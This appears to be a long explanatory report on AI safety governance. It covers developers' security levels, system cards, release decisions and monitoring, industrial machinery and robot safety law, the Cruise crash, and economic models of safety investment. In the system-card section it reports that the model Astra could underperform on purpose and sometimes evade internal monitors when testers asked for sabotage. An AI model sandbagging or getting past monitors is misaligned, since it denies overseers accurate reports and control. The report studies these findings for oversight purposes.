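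The frameworks rate security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale's higher levels cover more capable attackers. Google's standard for misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, this adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers that are not states. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet roughly level 4 for models that could help create new biological weapons, without promising to reach that level alone.

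Outsiders can see very little of how AI developers protect their models from theft. Secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description would help a thief, but it leaves the public with only the company's word that the protections work. An inspector bound to confidentiality could check them without publishing the details.

### What a system card contains

Most of this work results in a system card, a public report that a developer issues with a new model. Astra's card opens with the finding that the model reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. It then covers training data, safeguards for internal use, harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in web pages and documents, and alignment. OpenAI also kept a log of changes, which shows that the company corrected some health results after finding a mistake in the test setup.

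Some of OpenAI's findings about Astra are unflattering, and a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left them out. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to perform badly on purpose, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes get past internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI stresses that testers had asked for this behaviour, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

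The card's weakness is that many results compare Astra with the previous model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show whether the remaining misbehaviour is acceptable for a model with much greater hacking ability.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models together. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on sabotage in eight numbered claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The numbering lets a critic say exactly which step fails. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of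 the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, because Claude is the model family being assessed.

Outside readers use these documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the system card for Anthropic's November models and titled the discussion of one autonomy risk "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Criticism like this can embarrass a company, but it usually comes after the model is on sale.

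### The decision to release

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The staff who produce the evidence matter as much as those who review it, so a report that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in July attracted attention. OpenAI disputes the report and told Constantin that the team still exists (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

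Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans to develop or release models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous. The extra check makes sense here because almost any developer could use that argument to excuse almost any release.

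Other staff can also object. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full Risk Report, and the company promises to protect anyone who reports a breach of the policy. An outside review is required if the trust asks for one, though that review may stay private. One is also required if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

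Google's framework gives less detail about who decides. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

Except for Anthropic's trustees, who can withhold approval only in the case described above, everyone who can stop a release under these frameworks works for the company or sits on its board. These people know the evidence better than anyone else and can act within hours, but they also know what a delay would cost the company. Astra shows that a company can delay a model under its own rules, but one delay of several weeks is weak evidence of what would happen if the safeguards needed another year.

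### Staged release

Developers can release a model in stages and give some users more functions than others. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received Astra first and paying ChatGPT users followed within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

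Anthropic sells one model in two forms to different groups of users. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory can therefore get help that would be reckless to offer to anonymous users. The arrangement depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants and whether approved organisations protect their accounts.

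Releasing a model in stages gives a company time to find problems while few people have access. A few days is enough to catch a filter that blocks ordinary work, but probably not a rare form of misuse. A staged release works only if the developer has not published the model's weights.

### Monitoring and incident response

OpenAI monitors customers' use of Astra with systems similar to those it uses for its own staff. These systems check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the task continues. Constantin estimated that the company's new monitoring, which OpenAI hopes its future models will never trigger, requires about 20 per cent more computing power.

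Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as the reasoning is informative, and the Astra findings suggest that such monitoring may be getting less reliable. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to check a model's alignment without reading its reasoning. Anthropic plans to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments of models that could automate AI research.

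OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's controls from research to public release and how it handles incidents. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That is fast by human standards, but a software agent can do a lot in that time, so the automatic stop is probably the more important protection.

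After an incident, the company has to find the cause, fix it and decide whom to tell. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by changing its training environment and building a new test from what had happened. It also checked whether the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, and concluded that they would have. Hugging Face knew something had gone wrong because the damage was on its own systems, but when an incident stays inside a developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it.

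## Who checks AI when it is installed in factories, vehicles and robots?

Factories and carmakers were subject to safety law long before they used AI, so industrial AI comes with more legal duties than most frontier models do. A company that sells a robot arm in Europe, for example, has to meet a legal safety standard, while a chatbot company can largely choose its own. But industrial AI still depends heavily on companies testing their own work, because in most cases the manufacturer itself checks that the product meets the standard and signs a statement confirming it.

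### How a manufacturer approves its own machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (CECheck, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). Most of its requirements are goals, such as preventing errors in a control system's logic from leading to hazardous situations. The manufacturer decides how to meet them, records the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For most kinds of machine, nobody outside the company has to review any of this before the machine is sold.

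A manufacturer can make the job easier by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The law then presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Engineers from industry do much of the drafting, so companies help write the detailed rules they test against.

This is co-regulation, because public authorities can step in. A manufacturer must keep the technical file for at least ten years and hand over any source code needed to check compliance if an authority gives good reasons. A manufacturer that learns a machine it has sold breaks the rules and endangers people must tell the authorities immediately and correct, withdraw or recall the machine.

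The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for factory machines. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and inspectors often look at a robot only after a complaint or an injury.

Self-declaration is reasonable for machines that engineers understand well. A manufacturer can test whether a press stops when someone opens its gate, and an inspector can repeat the test years later. Self-declaration is harder to justify for software whose failures nobody can list in advance.

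### Developer, robot maker, integrator, plant

Several companies usually contribute to one installation. A robot maker sells an arm with no particular task, and a specialist called an integrator builds it into a robot cell with a gripper, conveyors and guards. The plant then runs the cell. If the arm uses a learned model, a fourth company may have built the model.

| Company | What it supplies | Main safety duty in the EU |
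|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A general vision or robot-control model | None under machinery law, unless it sells the software as a safety component |
| Robot maker | An arm without a specific task | Declare that the arm meets the relevant requirements; supply assembly instructions |
| Integrator | The complete cell | Assess the whole cell, declare conformity, attach the CE mark |
| Plant operator | The workplace and staff | Follow national workplace law; take on a manufacturer's duties if it builds a machine for its own use or substantially modifies one |

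Under the regulation, software counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to fulfil a safety function and someone sells it independently. A program that detects people and stops a robot arm would qualify, but a general model that helps the arm pick up brackets would not. The integrator is responsible for what the picking model does in the cell, usually without knowing how the developer trained it or what the next version will change.

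Updates make this harder. Anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" of a machine, other than a private individual changing their own, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If a plant installs a new vision model that makes the arm reach deeper into the bin and swing wider, but the existing guards still cover the wider swing, the plant needs no new declaration. That is sensible, but somebody has to notice that the swing has changed, and the plant may know less about the model than any other company in the supply chain.

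Machinery law also mainly protects people near the machine. The camera that inspects brake castings in the earlier example probably performs no safety function under that law, because a missed crack endangers a driver months later rather than the worker beside the conveyor. The parts maker would have to address that danger under vehicle safety and product liability law.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

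The main international standard for industrial robots divides responsibilities in the same way. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the danger depends on what the robot holds and who works nearby. For example, an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be lethal with a blade. Part 2 therefore emphasises risk assessment of the finished cell, according to The Robot Report.

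The 2025 revision was the first since 2011. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it clarifies the requirements for functional safety, meaning the parts of a control system that have to work to prevent an injury. It divides robots into two classes for this purpose and sets out a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. It also now covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety, and includes requirements for collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a space, that were previously in a separate document.

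These changes help an integrator decide how reliable a stop function has to be, whatever software determines the robot's movements, but they don't provide a way to certify the learned software. The standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires a company to follow it. The United States and Canada had adopted the previous version as national standards, and Control Design reported that both were working on adopting the new one.

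### A robot cell with a separate stop

For example, a robot arm in a factory cell might pick loose metal brackets out of a bin. A learned vision model uses images from a camera to select which bracket to take and how to grip it. A laser scanner scans the floor around the arm. When a person steps into the scanned area, the scanner signals a safety controller over two separate channels, and the controller stops the arm. The vision model cannot override this stop.

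The integrator can calculate how large the scanned area must be. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres (1.6 × 0.5). The scanner therefore has to detect them at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. The integrator can measure the reaction and stopping times on the finished cell.

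The stop function can also fail. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades such functions by how often they fail dangerously, which here means leaving the arm moving when it should stop. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d, a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers estimate the rate from how often each component fails, how well the system detects its own faults, and whether one event could disable both channels.

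A cell that runs 4,000 hours a year has an expected 0.0004 to 0.004 dangerous failures a year (4,000 hours × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ failures per hour). The higher figure is one failure in 250 years. A company with 1,000 such cells could expect up to four failures a year, although a person would be in danger only if they entered the cell before anyone found the fault.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. The company had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the overall job and another controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades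 Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

A 96 per cent success rate is impressive for loose parts on a real production line, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the task time or the line speed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 per cent to almost 100 if the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, but would probably be between 95 and 97 per cent if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

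The success rate is also a poor measure of whether the robots are safe to stand beside. A robot that makes 180 picks an hour and fails at 4 per cent of them will fail 28,800 times in 4,000 hours. That is millions of times the number of dangerous failures that performance level d allows, but most of the failed picks would only leave a bracket in the wrong place. A robot that bruised a worker's arm and still delivered the bracket would count as a success. A robot behind a locked fence might fail half the time without hurting anyone.

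Task failures are occasionally dangerous, for example if a robot grips a bracket badly and flings it across the room. The Machinery Regulation requires that no piece held by a machine fall or fly out. An integrator can deal with this without relying on the model to choose a good grip, by limiting the arm's speed, using a gripper that holds on when it loses power, or putting up a screen.

Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a safety test of hundreds of dangerous instructions disguised as normal requests to a robot. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. A different model controlled the robots' hands in the trial. The test is useful evidence about misuse, but its result can't be converted into failures per hour without knowing how often people will attempt such attacks.

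### Why engineers keep the stop outside the model

Suppose the integrator removed the scanner and relied on a learned model to spot people. If someone entered the area once an hour and the model missed 4 per cent of entries, the arm would fail to stop 160 times a year. To keep dangerous failures to 10⁻⁶ an hour, the model could miss no more than one entry in a million.

To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, the integrator would need about 3 million entries without a miss, by the same reasoning as in the brake-casting example. At one entry an hour, that would take one cell 750 years of operation, or 750 cells one year. An update to the model could make the results out of date.

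Copies of a learned model are also more likely than relays to fail for the same reason. Two relays in different cells rarely wear out on the same day, but 1,000 copies of a model may all fail to recognise a person in a certain type of reflective jacket. A second copy of the model would therefore be a poor backup for the first.

A stop that is separate from the model can interrupt production unnecessarily. A simple scanner stops the arm for a passing trolley as well as for a person, and workers under pressure may be tempted to switch the scanner off. A learned model might tell the two apart and slow the arm before anyone gets close. Gasgoo reports that Google's new model improves safety around people and obstacles. That is a good reason to add it to the cell, provided the scanner still stops the arm when the model is wrong.

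### Learned safety functions and outside assessment

The EU requires an outside assessment when a company uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories of product that a third party, known as a notified body, must assess. Four are conventional: vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated tools, and two kinds of equipment connected with mechanical transmissions. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in, when the learned system performs a safety function.

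The vision model in the bracket cell would not trigger this rule because it only chooses parts, so the integrator could normally declare the cell's conformity itself. If the integrator let a learning system decide when a person was too close, a notified body would have to assess it.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", though. Cristal Standards (2025) observes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also models that adjusted their parameters during training and then stayed fixed. Most industrial models are fixed, so few would need an outside assessment under the narrower reading. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" supports that reading, but one of the regulation's reasons for requiring a third party is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. That uncertainty also applies to a fixed model, because its maker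 cannot list all the inputs that would make it fail.

Under the regulation, control systems that evolve must not make a machine act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions made by software, and the data must stay available for a year. Neither the machine nor its operator may change a setting, even while the system is learning, if the change could create a hazard.

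There is still little technical guidance on safety functions that use machine learning. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, describes ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. The document is a technical report that describes risks and methods, so a manufacturer can't simply certify a product against it.

More detailed legal requirements are coming, but the European Commission still has to write them. An EU amendment published in July 2026 moves the rules for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk provisions for AI built into products start to apply on 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations without eliminating them, but that the effect depends on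 what the Commission writes.

IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery, while the consumer organisation BEUC warned that the wider amendment created "dangerous loopholes". One set of rules should be easier for a small machine builder to follow, but the Machinery Regulation will have applied for about 18 months before the new AI requirements are due.

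### Control systems and China's pilot programme

AI can cause physical damage without moving a robot if it is used in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and valves in water plants, refineries and power stations. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives advice on using AI in these systems. The American cybersecurity agency CISA published it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries.

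CISA warns that a model of an industrial process can drift over time. For example, a model trained on the normal pressure in a pipe might become unreliable after the plant replaces a pump. If it then classifies a dangerous pressure as normal, a mechanical relief valve will still open, because the valve responds to the pressure itself. CISA also warns of AI bypassing safety processes. An engineer who trusts a model's advice might disable an automatic shutdown that keeps halting production, and the plant would lose the protection meant to catch the model's mistakes.

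According to Cyber Compliance Watch's summary, the guidance recommends continuous testing, human oversight and a plan for incidents involving AI. Human oversight is probably the least dependable of these, because a person who has watched a model give correct answers for six months will find it hard to stay alert for a wrong one. The Machinery Regulation addresses this problem by requiring designers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration. The agencies' guidance also creates no new legal duties for plant operators.

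China's 2026 pilot programme covers ethics reviews of AI and related services, starting in provincial-level regions that have national AI pilot zones. Zeng Tieyong, who directs a mathematical AI centre at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University, argued in an interview carried by China Daily that the programme would extend regulation further into industrial settings. He mentioned privacy breaches, financial security and unclear responsibility for algorithms, but no requirements for how a machine must stop or how reliable its safety functions must be. Chinese factories still have to look to ordinary product and workplace rules for those requirements.

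### Humanoid robots

The separate stop is more complicated for a robot with legs, because stopping the robot may not make it safe. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine normally has to cut the power to its motors once its dangerous movements have stopped. A fixed arm can then hold its position with brakes, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

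The regulation allows an alternative called an operational stop, in which the power stays on and the machine monitors that it is not moving. That would keep a humanoid robot upright, but its balance software would have to work during an emergency. If that software is a learned model, the safety function is no longer independent of the model.

In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. ISO 10218 is a poor substitute because it is written mainly for robot arms, and Part 1 excludes consumer products and service robots used in places open to the public. Until there is an accepted test for falls, the simplest protection is to keep people out of the area where a humanoid works. That is practical for sorting brackets, but it removes much of the reason to buy a robot that fits into spaces built for people.

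### Self-certified cars

In Europe, a public authority approves each new type of road vehicle before sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. When robotaxis began carrying passengers, none of the standards required a test of whether software could drive.

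NHTSA tried to close part of this gap in 2021 by ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving and certain driver-assistance systems. In 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. EU institutions wait far longer for comparable figures on machines, because the Machinery Regulation has member states supply accident data every five years. But the American reports don't include the total distance each company's vehicles drove, so the reports alone can't show which system crashes least.

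A car cannot keep its safety function fully separate from its learned software. An emergency brake can work independently, but stopping in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing may be more dangerous than continuing. The car has to recognise its surroundings to choose a safe response, and it uses learned models to do that.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor bump, but here the car dragged her about 20 feet.

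California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar crash. NHTSA also found that Cruise's first crash reports had left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and submit to closer federal oversight for at least two years. The reporting order gave NHTSA a clear basis for penalising the omission, but the agency had depended on the company to describe its own crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business less than three months after the settlement.

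## When does it pay a company to be careful?

Cruise lost its California permits and paid a penalty after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but the pedestrian suffered the injuries. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside a business deal. A company that considers only its own profit will spend too little on preventing accidents that mostly hurt other people, unless customers, governments or courts give it another reason to be careful.

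### The investment condition

A company that wants to maximise its profit invests in a safety measure if

It pays a company to take a safety measure when (fall in accident probability × share of the loss the company bears × total loss) + extra revenue + subsidy > cost of the measure + cost of delay.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and extra testing that costs $3 million would cut its probability from 10 to 5 per cent. The testing prevents $5 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing from society's point of view. The company's answer depends on its circumstances (amounts in millions of dollars):

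| Situation | Benefit to the company | Cost to the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears the whole loss | 5.0 | 3.0 | Invest |
| It bears 20 per cent of the loss | 1.0 | 3.0 | Decline |
| Customers also pay 1.5 more, and a subsidy adds 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Invest |
| Testing also delays the launch, and a rival takes 2.0 of sales | 3.5 | 5.0 | Decline |
| A rule delays the rival by as much | 3.5 | 3.0 | Invest |

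The $2 million cost of delay differs from the other costs because the rival gains what the company loses. Society may lose a little if customers settle for a product they like less. So the company turns down a worthwhile measure mainly because sales would move to the rival. The lost sales matter more to society if the rival's product is more dangerous.

Extra revenue depends on whether customers can see the improvement and benefit from it. A parts maker can test two inspection cameras and pay more for the one that misses fewer cracks. A filter against biological misuse mostly protects people who aren't customers, and its false alarms annoy some customers. It may therefore reduce revenue, which helps explain why Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August.

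A company is likely to bear the smallest share of the loss in the worst disasters, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.42 trillion on 30 November 2026, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). If one of its models did $20 trillion of harm, the company could pay for at most about 7 per cent of it, even if a court held it liable for all of it. Its shareholders would lose no more from a disaster twice as large. Stricter liability law can therefore raise the company's share only up to that limit.

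### Racing a rival

The last row of the table needs a rule that binds both companies. It isn't enough for the rival to be careful by choice. Suppose two similar companies face the same decision about the $3 million of testing, and whichever one skips it alone takes $2 million of sales from the other. One company's net gain, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | The rival tests | The rival skips testing |
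|---|---|---|
| The company tests | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| The company skips testing | +2.0 | 0 |

The company earns $1.5 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out too, so both skip them and earn nothing extra, although each would earn $0.5 million more if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

People inside the industry describe their position in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

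A penalty for skipping the tests would solve the problem in the example if it cost a company more than $1.5 million on average. If inspectors caught every offender, a fine slightly above $1.5 million would be enough. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $15 million. The companies could also agree to penalise each other, although competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

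### Voluntary pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies such pledges with a mathematical model of a race between two companies. Being careful costs a little money and takes a lot of time. A careless company works faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but may suffer a disaster and lose all its winnings. The first company to finish takes the whole prize, and if both finish together, they share it.

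The prize in the example is so large that the direct cost of safety hardly matters, and the benefit of carelessness comes almost entirely from speed. Two careless companies finish 1.5 times as quickly as two careful ones, so they are jointly better off if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, where *p* is the probability of disaster. This is true when *p* is below one third.

A company deciding alone will take much larger risks. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, it gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, or a quarter on average. If it is careless, it gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, or three quarters on average. It also gets the prize 1.5 times as fast, unless there is a disaster, which has probability *p*. Being careless is therefore better for the company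 when 1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 0.25, or when *p* is below about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the companies would do better if both were careful, but each has a reason to race.

Han and colleagues then let companies pledge to be careful. A pledge takes effect only if both companies make it. If one breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. A company that refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but most of those willing to pledge will race against it, so refusing gives it little head start.

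The researchers simulated a population of companies that copy whichever strategy earns the most. When the risk was low, most companies raced and openly refused to pledge. In the lower part of the range of risk where companies' joint and individual interests conflict, the most common strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge and punish cheats. At higher risks, most companies were careful without pledging. Punishing every careless company, whether or not it had pledged, did worse in some cases because it also slowed companies down when the risk was small.

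This is probably the best theoretical argument for voluntary commitments, but it gives little support to the White House accord, which has no penalties. Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive even with penalties if punishing a rival slowed the punisher down too much. Their definition of the common good is also narrow, because a disaster in the model destroys only the careless company's own winnings and hurts nobody outside the race. If bystanders could die, racing would be in the common interest over a smaller range of risks, or never. A company that honestly refused to pledge could also endanger them without facing a penalty.

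Han and colleagues also assume that cheating comes to light. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private inspectors who may or may not be good at detecting it. Good inspectors cost more to run, and companies can see how good an inspector is before deciding how to behave. Paying inspectors only for the offenders they catch can leave them with no reason to become good, because a good inspector deters companies from cheating, catches hardly anyone and so earns very little. The paper recommends paying inspectors every time unless they turn out to have missed something they should have found. The government then needs some way of discovering what they missed.

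### Rules for deployers alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examined the relationship between the developer of a general-purpose AI model and a deployer that adapts it. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Revenue grows in proportion to the final safety level, while each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

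In the simplest version, with an equal split, each company adds 0.25 units of safety when there is no regulation. The product ends up at 0.5, and each company makes a profit of about 0.19. Now suppose the law forbids the deployer from selling anything below 0.49, slightly less than the product's existing level. The developer knows that the deployer will have to reach 0.49, so it adds nothing. The deployer adds all 0.49 units itself, and the product is less safe than it was without the law. The deployer's profit falls to 0.005, still slightly better than giving up, while the developer's rises to 0.245.

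The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type in which the two companies share the revenue has some weak rule that backfires. In another example, with one developer and three deployers, a rule that applied only to deployers made two of the three products less safe.

Regulating both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe as without regulation and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't reliably arrange this themselves, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer could earn about 0.31 by adding only 0.25, and a developer that expected this would not go to 0.5. The law lets each company trust the other, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

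European machinery law resembles the rule that backfires, because it puts duties on the company that completes a robot cell but usually none on the developer of the general model inside it. The danger is smaller for a cell with a stop that is separate from the model than for a product whose safety depends mostly on the model, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice.

### Competition among deployers

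*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a more detailed model and does not find that weak rules backfire. In the model, one developer supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays for the mistake and the developer does not. Both the developer and the agency can reduce such mistakes by paying for more safety training.

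Competition makes the agencies more careful than would be best for the industry's profits. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. But competition also reduces what each agency earns, so more competition can lower total spending on safety.

The developer may spend too little on safety, even though safer models let it charge higher fees. Suppose an improvement costs $6 million and would save ten agencies $1 million each. If the developer can charge each agency half of what it saves, it would earn only $5 million from the improvement, so it declines to make it. The agencies would gain if they paid for the improvement together, but each bargains with the developer separately. A subsidy to the developer could help, and Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

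Tsoy's results probably differ from those of Laufer and colleagues partly because of when the companies bargain. In Tsoy's model, the developer and the agencies settle the fee after the developer has done its safety training. If the developer skimps on that training, the agencies have more work to do and will pay less for the model. When the companies split the revenue in advance, the developer can skimp without losing its share. A government that wants to regulate deployers alone therefore needs to know how their contracts with developers work. If it doesn't, regulating both is safer, because minimum standards for developers and for deployers each raised or maintained safety spending in Tsoy's model, though very strict ones could drive companies out of the market.

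### Real companies

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and in the two supply-chain models, harm to the public reduces a company's profits only where customers or regulators make the company pay for it. The reassuring results about competition therefore concern everyday mistakes that customers notice, and provide little evidence about a stolen frontier model or an AI-assisted attack.

Enforcement is perfect in both supply-chain models, so a company that must reach a certain level of safety does reach it. An agency can check whether a chatbot gives the right cancellation terms, but nobody can yet measure a frontier model's overall safety on a single scale, although Laufer and colleagues assume this is possible. If a regulator sets a minimum test score, companies can reach it without making their models much safer.

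Companies also rarely know how much a safety measure reduces the probability of an accident. In the invented example, the company with extra revenue and a subsidy invests because the testing cuts the probability by five percentage points. If its engineers can only narrow the cut to between two and eight points, the benefit is between $2.9 million and $4.1 million, and the cost is $3 million. An honest manager could decide either way, and a manager with a launch date to meet will be tempted to use the lower estimate.

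Some of the unrealistic assumptions make companies look more reckless than they are. In the race that Han and colleagues describe, finishing second is worth nothing, but a real developer that is two months behind still has paying customers. Real competition would become more like that race if AI could do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Real companies also have founders and staff who care about things other than profit.

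### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a test of these ideas on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

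*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on making AI more capable. Rojas also reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Existing models stayed on sale, but this pause may cost more in the short run than the training delay because it affects products that are closer to earning money.

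Anthropic's main rivals did not stop for those six weeks, so the simple theory would predict that a profit-seeking company would refuse to delay. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that METR had recently found Anthropic improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each lost week means more lost progress.

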